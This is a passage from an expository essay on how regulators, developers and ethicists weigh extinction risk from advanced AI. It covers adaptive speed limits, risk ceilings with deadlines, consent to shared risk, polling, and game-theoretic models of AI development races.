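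The regulator could use taxes, fixed caps or more complicated schemes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. Using only its own information, the regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge, and makes that path the limit. The limit changes as the regulator learns more, and the company may always go slower.

Suppose that scaling up would bring society a gain of 1 if the technology is good and a loss of 1 if it is bad, and that the company gets all of the gain but bears half of the loss. Society should go ahead if the chance of a bad technology is below 50 percent, while the company wants to go ahead at anything below 67 percent. At 60 percent, the speed limit stops the company from scaling up when society wouldn't want it to. If the company privately learns that the chance is 80 percent, it stops by itself,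 as society would want. The company chooses to slow down only when the risk is already high enough that society would want it to, so the regulator can safely let it go slower than the limit.

No policy can guarantee the regulator more than it would get by controlling development itself, because the company might know nothing extra. The speed limit guarantees at least that much. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to change the rule may speed up or slow down to influence the new one.

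This deals with uncertainty about the company but not about extinction. To set the limit, the regulator still needs its own estimate of the probability that the technology is bad. In the example, a regulator who puts that probability at 5 percent lets the company go ahead, and one who puts it at 60 percent doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the choice of limits to democratic deliberation.

They also describe how to include safety work, by assuming that a bad technology can become good over time, though more slowly if it has already reached a large scale. A slower pace then provides both information and protection. The amount of protection depends on how productive the safety work is, which is also unknown.

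### A cap on danger and a cap on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that productivity. It starts from four ways of slowing a leading AI company that the AI Futures Project has listed:

| Option | The AI Futures Project's example | What a regulator has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No improvement of frontier systems for a time, with all computing power serving customers | That no computing power trains or improves models |
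| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its computing power |
| Lag | AI research uses only models at least nine months old | Which model the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The danger itself, as judged by outside assessors |

A company that stayed at a ceiling of 1 percent a month for 30 months would run a total risk of about 26 percent. Three companies at that ceiling would together run a total risk of about 30 percent in one year.

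Gan combines a ceiling close to 1 percent with a deadline. Each stage of development must arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months represent the time a rival would need to catch up. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable and research to make it safer. Safety knowledge builds up and makes every later system less dangerous.

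In the main scenario, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. Six halvings would cut the danger by a factor of 64, so the company needs slightly fewer than six. If it puts all its computing power into safety, and research is as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, because full-speed development takes 18 and the deadline allows 12 more. If safety research were only half as productive, the halvings alone would take about 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises under any policy. To keep both, research must be at least 57 percent as productive as assumed.

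A company near that minimum also needs time to build the system. Gan proposes putting all computing power into safety first and then repeating the full-speed path. This is possible because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. A company that starts that path a year late has four times as much, so it can match the original pace of research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The company can keep both promises if safety research is at least about 21 percent more productive than the minimum, or roughly 69 percent as productive as assumed.

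At that productivity, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and they get nothing for the first two years. If the regulator could show that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, seven and a half months of safety work at the start would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent.

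When to do the safety work is a separate question. Research on later systems may be more productive, and its findings have less time to become outdated. But a company that waits has less protection against the earlier dangers, and if the danger exceeds the ceiling in one month, a later pause can't undo that.

The 75 percent is a judgement that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's example and used as an input to the model. Gan also fitted the assumed productivity of safety research to the same group's judgements. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, which may not lead to extinction. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and everything else stayed the same, the final system would be only about four times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. About six months of safety work would then be enough, and the minimum productivity of safety research would fall from 57 to about 20 percent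 of the assumed figure.

Gan's guarantee has to hold at the lowest productivity of safety research that the regulator can't rule out, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses the worst probability in a range. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research achieves almost nothing, no guarantee is possible. Gan also keeps the starting danger fixed throughout, though it is the number people disagree about most.

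The same disagreement recurs every month when the ceiling is enforced. Suppose the assessors can say only that a company's current danger lies between 0.2 and 1.5 percent a month. The midpoint, 0.85 percent, is below the ceiling, but the top of the range is above it. Under the Hurwicz mix, the assessors should stop the company if they give the top more than about 62 percent of the weight. Rules about computing power avoid this decision, because an inspector can check how a company uses its chips without estimating the danger. But under those rules, the remaining danger depends on how well the safety research works.

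## Who bears the risk, and who may accept it?

A regulator who sets a limit on risk chooses for everyone, as do the planners in the earlier models. Few of those models account for how the risk is spread or whether anyone agreed to it.

Jones's planner is indifferent between a one-in-ten chance that everyone on Earth dies and a lottery that kills one person in ten, chosen at random. With eight billion people alive, the expected death toll is 800 million in both cases, and each person faces the same 10 percent risk.

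### Reasons to care about the difference

The clearest reason to prefer the lottery is that humanity survives it. Olle Häggström, the mathematician who attacked Bostrom's paper, had already shown how much this can matter in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has an expected toll of 8,000, or 10 billion if we also count the 10¹⁶ people who, on one of Bostrom's estimates, could still live on Earth. Häggström now considers future generations "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI, because people who expect it to kill their families by 2030 need no further reason to act. That may be good advice for persuading people, but it doesn't help us choose between the two disasters, since a family faces the same risk in both.

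The absence of survivors can matter even to someone who counts only people now alive. After the lottery, 7.2 billion people remain to raise the orphans and finish what the dead started. Many people want their children, their country or their work to outlast them, and extinction would defeat all of those wishes. But extinction also leaves nobody to grieve, so a person who cared only about suffering might prefer the chance of extinction to the lottery.

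Others think that harm grows faster than the number of deaths. If harm is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 1.2, eight billion deaths are about 16 times as bad as 800 million. A 6 percent chance of extinction is then about as bad as the lottery.

A wish to share risks equally has the opposite effect. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Ralph Keeney (1980) considered planners whose utility depends only on the number of deaths. He proved that if they prefer to spread a given amount of risk more evenly, they must be risk-prone about the death toll, meaning they prefer a gamble to a certain toll with the same average.

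Suppose one of two people will certainly die and the other is safe. Giving each an independent 50 percent chance of death would make their risks equal. The average is still one death, but there is now a 25 percent chance that nobody dies and a 25 percent chance that both do. A planner who prefers the equal risks accepts a chance of losing both people in return for a chance of losing neither. With eight billion people, a planner with the same preference would choose a one-in-ten chance of extinction over the certain loss of 800 million. *Equity and Public Risk* also shows that this preference for equal risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

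The proof assumes a planner who counts only deaths. Such a planner can't distinguish a victim chosen by lot from one chosen in advance, and so can favour equal risks only by favouring gambles on the number of deaths. Someone who values fairness separately can want equal risks and still dread extinction. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) later distinguished the fairness of the risks beforehand from the fairness of the deaths afterwards. Extinction is perfectly fair by the second measure because everyone dies, but few people would count that in its favour.

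Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) tested Keeney's idea in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* by asking people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N and a separate 1/N risk of death for each person. If N is large, the separate risks leave a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that at least two people do. A majority showed aversion to catastrophe, which favours the certain death. Keller and Sarin (1988), in *Equity in Social Risk*, found that people consider both kinds of fairness as well as the number of deaths. These experiments suggest that most people would prefer the lottery to the chance of extinction, but choosing between one death and a few is very different from making a choice that puts everyone at risk.

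### The worst state and the worst-off people

"Protect against the worst" can mean guarding against the worst state of the world or, as in Rawls's theory, protecting the worst-off person. If the worst state is extinction from AI, guarding against it favours delay. But the worst-off person might be someone dying young of a disease that only a superintelligence could cure in time, and delay would take away that chance.

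Bostrom examines the second idea through prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. He finds that it usually shortens the optimal delay before launch. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and the ill have less time to wait for better odds.

His basic timing formula shows how much people's interests differ. The table assumes that safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year and that a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years of life.

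| Expected years left without superintelligence | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait if the risk is 20% today | Best wait if it is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | none | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and a planner chooses for two people, one with 10 years left and one with 60. Launching now gives each of them 700 expected years. Waiting 9.4 years gives the first about 451 and the second about 983. Waiting gives a slightly higher total, 1,435 years compared with 1,400. But if the planner gives the first person's years even 15 percent more weight, launching now gives the higher total.

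Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, so their youth is not a reason to expect them to benefit from waiting. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. The gap in average remaining years is considerably smaller.

The result also depends on who counts as badly off. If it is people with few years left, the old get extra weight and the best launch date moves earlier, but if it is people who have lived few years so far, the young get extra weight and the date moves later. Bostrom rejects the second standard with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. The "full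 cup" view, on which years beyond about seventy add little, would significantly lengthen the best wait, because the old would have little to gain and the young could lose most of a normal life.

All this assumes that the benefits reach the people who need them. In another paper from the same year, Keeney (1980) pointed out that one group often bears the risk of a project such as a power plant while a different group gets the benefit. Extinction would kill everyone, but the owners of a successful AI company might gain far more than a farmer in a poor country. Bostrom mentions such differences but leaves them aside. They affect his argument less than one might expect. In the example above, the person with 10 years left would still do better with an immediate launch than with the 9.4-year wait even if they had only a 2 percent chance of getting the treatment, because the possible gain of 1,400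 years is so large. Access would matter much more with discounting or on the "full cup" view.

Wealth also divides people, since poorer people accept more risk for growth in Jones's first model. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the average American would accept an extinction hazard of up to 1.7 percent a year, while someone who consumes a quarter as much would accept up to 13 percent. Bostrom describes this mechanism, which comes from Jones's earlier work, as "safety as a luxury good". If rich countries decide, they may therefore choose more caution than poor people would want. But the formula doesn't work for the very poorest. It gives a year of life a value of zero at one-seventh of American consumption, about $5,700 a year, and many people live on less than that without thinking their lives worthless.

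### The taxi driver and the bridge

People can also object to a risk because nobody asked for their consent. Häggström imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A drawbridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide on the release of GPT-5. Häggström observes that the driver at least asks the passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

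Refusing the jump requires no special aversion to risk. Under plain expected utility, saving five minutes justifies a risk of at most about one in four million for people with 40 years left, so a 1 percent risk is about 40,000 times too high. Häggström concedes that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but he argues that the differences between the two cases call for even more restraint from Altman. His argument is fair regarding the unknown odds and the missing permission, but the larger stakes are less decisive, because the possible benefit has grown along with the possible loss.

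The point about permission holds even when the benefit is large. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the five minutes would save her life. On average, the jump now saves more lives than it takes, but the other passengers could still expect the driver to ask them first.

Häggström asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent" rather than the agreement of every person. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse, but if everyone could refuse a project that affects the whole world, no such project would ever go ahead. If they can't refuse, Häggström reports, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would not call it informed consent. Collective consent would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström sets a more definite minimum, the consent of "a solid majority of the world's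 population".

The Manhattan Project is a precedent for going ahead without any of this. Its physicists checked whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and the project carried out the test in July 1945, although they called further work "highly desirable" at the end of their report. Today a few executives are in a similar position. Growiec and Prettner write that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have mentioned probabilities of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 percent in interviews, while their companies continue to build AI.

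Any consent would also have to cover the total risk. Häggström warns that if the public accepted a 2 percent chance of extinction for one new model, every company could claim the same allowance for every release. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. To keep the total risk across 35 releases below 2 percent, each would have to carry a risk below about one in 1,700.

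### Did anyone consent to the delay?

An advocate of speed can reply that waiting also leads to the deaths of people who did not consent to it. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause. Some of them would have preferred to risk a launch, and a vote for the pause would overrule them.

Neither launching advanced AI nor pausing can have everyone's agreement, but that doesn't make the two choices equivalent. A dying patient may take an experimental drug because the patient bears the risk. A launch would put healthy people at risk for the sake of the dying, who can't consent on their behalf. People who die of disease during a pause die of something they would have faced anyway.

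Still, a government that imposes a pause and so prevents a company from developing a cure owes the people who needed it a justification, much as it would if it banned a medicine. Häggström's rule requires a solid majority for a launch but none for a delay. If "solid" means two-thirds and 55 percent of the world wants to launch, the other 45 percent can block it, and the people who die during the delay have no recourse.

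The best defence of this imbalance is that voters can end a pause next year, but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. That justifies a higher bar for launching, but not an unlimited one, because ending a pause doesn't bring back the people who died during it. A vote would also leave out children, who have the most to gain from a longer wait, according to the figures in the table.

### Choosing for people who haven't been asked

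Buchak argues that when we choose for another person, we should use that person's own attitude to risk. If we don't know it, we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason, so that they can't reasonably complain that we gambled too freely. Since we know nothing about the attitudes of future people, she concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. She has climate change particularly in mind. Andreas Mogensen (2024) sets out and criticises this rule in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*.

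Buchak suggests that the limit of reasonable risk aversion is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. In her risk-weighted formula, a 50 percent chance of an improvement then gets a weight of one-sixth, which corresponds to a k of about 2.6. If success would make life twice as good, the break-even extinction risk is 23 percent, compared with 50 percent under expected utility. For Jones's case with halved mortality and 10 percent growth, it is 12 percent instead of 29. But for Bostrom's 35-fold gain it is still 75 percent, so even the most cautious attitude she thinks reasonable would not by itself rule out a very dangerous launch.

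Mogensen asks how to apply such a rule to a group. One method weighs each person's prospects and then adds up the results. Another adds up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then weighs the totals. Under expected utility, both methods give the same answer if the same people exist in every outcome. The answers can differ when bad outcomes get extra weight, as in the two disasters at the start of this section. The table uses k = 2, with life worth 1 and death 0.

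| Disaster | Weigh each person's prospects, then average | Average everyone's welfare, then weigh |
|---|---|---|
| One person in ten dies by lottery | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| One-in-ten chance that everyone dies | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Each person has a 90 percent chance of survival in both cases, so the first method ranks the two cases equally. The second method ranks the lottery higher because the number of survivors is certain under the lottery.

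Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes requires the first method. In his example, two gambles differ only in which of two people gets which prize, so the total is the same whatever happens. Both people are cautious and prefer the same gamble. The second method ranks the gambles equally, but choosing the one neither person wanted would hardly respect their attitudes. If he is right, respect for people's attitudes to their own risk of death gives no reason to treat extinction as worse than the lottery, and any such reason has to come from something else, such as the lost future.

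The first method breaks down when a choice determines who will exist. To weigh a person's prospects, we need to know how well off they would be in every outcome, and Mogensen argues that people have no level of welfare in outcomes where they never exist. On this view, if a launch killed everyone in 2030, a child who would otherwise have been born in 2100 would be neither better nor worse off. Some philosophers would assign zero welfare to people in outcomes where they never exist, but Mogensen finds this no more credible than assigning a temperature to logic.

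He also considers evaluating each possible population's prospects assuming that it exists, then weighing the populations against one another. Timothy Luke Williamson gives an example in which this procedure counts adding a person with a life worth living as a loss. Two gambles are identical except that the second adds such a person in one of three equally likely states. The procedure values the first gamble at 6.67 and the second at only 4.56. The extra person makes the populations in two of the states the same, so the procedure merges those states and applies caution twice, once within the merged population and once between populations.

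We could apply Buchak's cautious default only to people who are certain to exist. Mogensen finds this perfectly reasonable, but it makes the principle largely irrelevant to the long-run future. The principle would still cover people now alive, who bear the risk of a launch and could live longer because of it. But for them, the default is only a substitute for finding out what they want.

Pettigrew's argument that donors who aren't cautious themselves should still favour a quiet end to humanity relies on the second method. In reply to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper, he said that the only thing we have to justify to the people affected is our attitude to risk, which we can then apply to total welfare. Mogensen answers that this would still allow us to override a preference that everyone affected shares. He adds that people who care only about good outcomes have no reason to adopt other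 people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew was addressing such people, so this is a serious problem for his argument.

### What the polls have asked

A search found no survey from 2025 or 2026 on what probability of extinction the public would accept in return for AI's benefits. Existing polls cover the benefits, the dangers and policy separately.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) polled 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" and then rated possible benefits as reasons to develop it and possible risks as reasons not to. The potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop it according to 66 percent, and 58 percent called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to go ahead. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24 percent must have called both good reasons. The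 poll did not ask how much of the risk they would accept for the benefit. Extinction was a bad reason not to develop the technology according to 23 percent of all respondents, which could mean that they would accept the risk or that they don't believe in it.

The Future of Life Institute's summary of the poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), emphasises that 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so it is not neutral. "Proven safe" could also mean no risk to one respondent and a one-in-a-thousand risk to another.

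Wording can also change the answers. *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong post, describes informal polls of 200 to 500 Americans each. 6 percent thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75 percent thought it was a bad one. When the question was about AI that improves itself, 12 percent were in favour and 69 percent against.

Voters may also fear extinction without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues. The "don't care" in the title overstates this result, because someone can rank the cost of living and health care higher without accepting extinction.

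Häggström's guess that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent risk in exchange for a life of 1,000 years therefore remains untested. A useful survey would have to state the benefit and the risk together. It would also have to include the option of a later, safer launch, since people who would rather launch now than never might still prefer to wait.

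## Does caution still favour delay when a rival will not wait?

Waiting leads to a later, safer launch only if nobody else launches first. A planner choosing for the whole world can count on that, but a single company or country can't. Its delay gives a rival some chance of launching first, with whatever precautions the rival takes.

### One developer and one rival

Suppose a developer values its own successful launch at 1, a rival's success at 0.7 and extinction at 0. If the rival succeeds, people survive and share many of the benefits, but the developer loses profit, influence or security. Launching now carries a 30 percent risk of extinction. Waiting would cut the risk from the developer's own launch to 10 percent, but would give the rival a 50 percent chance of launching first, also with a 30 percent risk of extinction.

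| Outcome | Launch now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Own success (1) | 70% | 45% |
| Rival's success (0.7) | 0% | 35% |
| Extinction (0) | 30% | 20% |

Launching now has an expected utility of 0.70, and delay has 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.695, so a developer who maximises expected utility narrowly prefers to launch. Under Buchak's rule with r(x) = x², launching now is worth 0.7² = 0.49. Delay gives an 80 percent chance of at least 0.7 and a 45 percent chance of 1, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.45² = 0.509, and the cautious developer waits.

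The choice changes because the two options were already almost equal. If q is the chance of being overtaken, the expected utility of delay is 0.9 − 0.41q, which falls to 0.70, the value of racing, at a break-even q of about 49 percent. With r(x) = x², the break-even chance is 54 percent, so a cautious developer who saw a 60 percent chance of being overtaken would still race. A much steeper function, with k = 5, raises the break-even chance to 74 percent.

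Maximin gives no answer here, because either choice could end in extinction.

A more reckless rival makes delay less attractive. If the rival's launch carried a 60 percent risk, the total risk of extinction under delay would be 35 percent, higher than the 30 percent from launching now, and caution would favour racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions the position that the danger of misaligned AI is a reason to race, and some people who hold it may be reasoning this way. In this example, though, delay lowers the total risk unless the rival's launch is clearly more dangerous than one's own, with a risk of at least 50 percent.

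### Is losing the race as bad as extinction?

The result depends heavily on the 0.7. This table shows how likely the rival must be to launch first before racing becomes the better choice, with the other numbers unchanged:

| Value of a rival's success | Expected utility | r(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as one's own) | never | never |
| 0.7 | 49% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 39% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 22% | 22% |
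| −1 (much worse than extinction) | 13% | 11% |

If a rival's victory is as bad as extinction, the developer's own success is the only good outcome. Whatever its risk function, the developer should then choose the option that makes that success most likely, so extra caution does not change the choice. With an even chance of being overtaken, the developer would launch immediately at any extinction risk below 55 percent.

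If a rival's victory is worse than extinction, caution favours racing, as the last row shows. Maximin, which previously left the choice open, now requires an immediate launch, however unlikely the rival is to win, because the rival can win only if the launch is delayed.

Much of the case for racing therefore comes from this ranking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the growth model discussed earlier, wrote of the race with China that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", in a passage that *Against Racing to AGI* quotes. Taken literally, this makes losing the race almost as bad as extinction. *Against Racing to AGI* doubts that winning would allow one side to dominate the others completely. Without such dominance, the loser would keep much of what it values.

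Someone who ranks a rival's victory equal to extinction has to be indifferent between a world the rival leads and a world with nobody in it. That is a reasonable view of some permanent tyrannies, but a rival's victory might not lead to one. If the victory had a one-in-four chance of producing a tyranny as bad as extinction and were otherwise worth 0.7, it would be worth about 0.53 overall.

### How rivals cut precautions

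So far the developer has chosen only when to launch. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016), competing teams choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The 0.7 in the example corresponds to an enmity of 0.3.

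Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now has a more dangerous system, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own choice alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. For μ = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

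| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.3 | 5 teams, e = 0.3 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 49% | 62% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 27% | 51% | 67% | 83% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer. So does ignorance of the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader that knows its lead is narrow cuts them to stay ahead. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But if capability matters much more (μ = 3), enmity is 0.3 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 6 to 4 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five is rarely weak.

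These teams maximise expected utility. If they instead used the risk function r(x) = x² and did not know any team's capability, the equilibrium safety level would be s = μ[(1 − e)/e + 1/n]. Five teams with an enmity of 0.3 would then take full precautions, and the risk would fall from 33 percent to zero. Caution makes teams safer only if they would rather lose to a rival than die, so with an enmity of 1 the safety level does not change and the risk stays at 80 percent.

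Later work disagrees about the effect of extra competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of doom. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead models players competing through an unsafe activity that kills everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make each player less reckless. The case for merging several AI companies into two is therefore weaker than the case for avoiding a race altogether.

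### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms in the market passes a critical level, they race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

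In the first example, suppose the rival is certain to launch first whenever the developer waits, and extinction is worth −3 instead of 0. Launching now is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and waiting is worth 0.49 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.41. The developer launches even though launching has a negative expected value. The difference of 0.21 would be the same if extinction were worth −3,000, because the risk of extinction is 30 percent either way.

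*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on this kind of cancellation. Because the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, its size does not affect the choice between waiting and deploying. Maximin failed to rank the two options for a similar reason. But the catastrophe cancels out only if waiting leaves its probability unchanged. In the original example, waiting lowers that probability from 30 to 20 percent, and even someone maximizing expected utility would wait if the utility of extinction were below −0.05.

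A firm in this position can still gain from a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita says in the UChicago Harris article that this may be why some firms call for regulation while investing billions in development. In the model, a single firm can also slow the race if it can convincingly commit to more safety, because its competitors should then slow down too.

### When both sides can wait

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that it would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men to introduce the problem of a joint choice.

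Suppose both developers in the example can delay. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of launching first. If only one delays, the other launches first for certain. The table gives one developer's expected utility:

| | Rival delays | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.765 | 0.49 |
| Launch now | 0.70 | 0.595 |

Each developer does best by copying the other. Mutual delay is therefore stable even if nobody punishes racing, but a race is stable too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the others to leave.

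Delay is the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is at least 62 percent likely to delay too. With r(x) = x², the threshold falls to 27 percent. Caution about extinction therefore makes much more difference when the rival might cooperate than when it will never wait.

Ambiguity about the rival has the opposite effect. A developer that can't assign any odds to the rival's behaviour and judges each option by its worst case compares 0.49 with 0.595 and launches.

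If each side considers the other's victory as bad as extinction, mutual delay is worth 0.45 to each, while launching against a rival who waits is worth 0.70. Launching is better whatever the rival does, although both sides would prefer mutual delay to a race, which is worth 0.35 to each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and caution doesn't change it because each side's only good outcome is again its own success. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper on the United States and China, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country sabotages the other, and adds existential risk only in a later version of the model.

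*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, considers a pause in which nobody builds a superintelligence at all. Let W be the gain from winning and D the loss from extinction, both compared with that pause. Breaking the pause is a bad bet if the risk of extinction is above

W/(W + D).

This is the break-even probability p* from the running example, where W = G − 1 and D = 1, so p* = 1 − 1/G. Under expected utility, a joint pause is stable if each side would refuse to launch even without a rival. Putting extra weight on bad outcomes lowers p*, so each side would refuse over a wider range of risks.

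According to the post, the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because nobody loses while everyone pauses. This holds for a permanent pause, but a joint delay ends in a launch. Half the time the rival is the one who launches, so it matters again how a rival's victory ranks against the other outcomes.

The post's author considers it conservative to assume that extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, which makes a pause stable at a risk of 10 percent. That corresponds to a G of only 1.11. With Bostrom's G of 35, the risk would have to exceed 97 percent for a pause to be stable. One commenter objected that a fast launch could let a decision-maker who expects to die of old age live almost forever. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't take life extension into account, though heads of AI companies might.

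Both sides also have to believe in the danger. Suppose G is 2, and one side puts the risk at 60 percent and the other at 20 percent. The second side will race even if the first pauses, and the first then does better by racing too. In Polborn's model too, only the most reckless player determines which levels of unsafe activity can last. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives each country its own risk threshold, which depends on the capability gap between them. If the risk is above both thresholds, each country's best response is to pause.

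### Seeing the other side slow down

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop for good, and further development risks disaster. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk added by a little more progress equals the percentage increase in profits it would bring if the rival made no progress. For example, if another month of development would raise profits by 2 percent, both stop by the time that month carries a 2 percent risk of disaster.

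If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind while the other keeps adding to the danger. Both may then race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm thinks the other may be irrational and never stop. Learning of a stop sooner can also do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

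Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, measured against a top development speed of 1, and there is no danger as long as capability stays within what safety allows. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the effective hazard, which summarises the danger of racing from the edge of safety:

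| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety |

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to keep pace with safety, but a leader that slows down for a rival who will keep racing ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Between the two cutoffs, the firms can hold to a slower pace if each threatens to race for ever once the other speeds up.

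That threat works only if each firm learns soon enough that its rival has sped up. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a new system can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, a long enough lag in detection therefore makes the slower pace impossible to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag.

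In *Racing to the Precipice*, more information made the race more dangerous, but teams there choose their precautions once and can't respond to one another. Information helps here because firms can see a rival speed up and respond. They need to see the rival's current progress, since the threat of a response depends on catching a breach early. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* avoids this problem with a twelve-month deadline that treats a rival's lag as fixed.

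The firms in both models care only about profits and give disaster no extra weight. Fudenberg and Koh note that keeping pace would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to everyone else.

Governments would need similar ways to check on one another. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose building the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work before anyone decides to halt it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They judge that an internationally coordinated halt carries a low risk of war and of losing control of AI, while an American national project to win the race carries a high risk of both. They concede that a halt would be hard to implement and would slow the benefits of AI, and they rate its risk of locking in a bad regime as moderate.

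## How do advocates of speed and of delay use these rules?

In public debates about the pace of AI development, few people state the rule they use to weigh its dangers. We can usually infer it from what they count, what they leave out and what evidence would change their minds.

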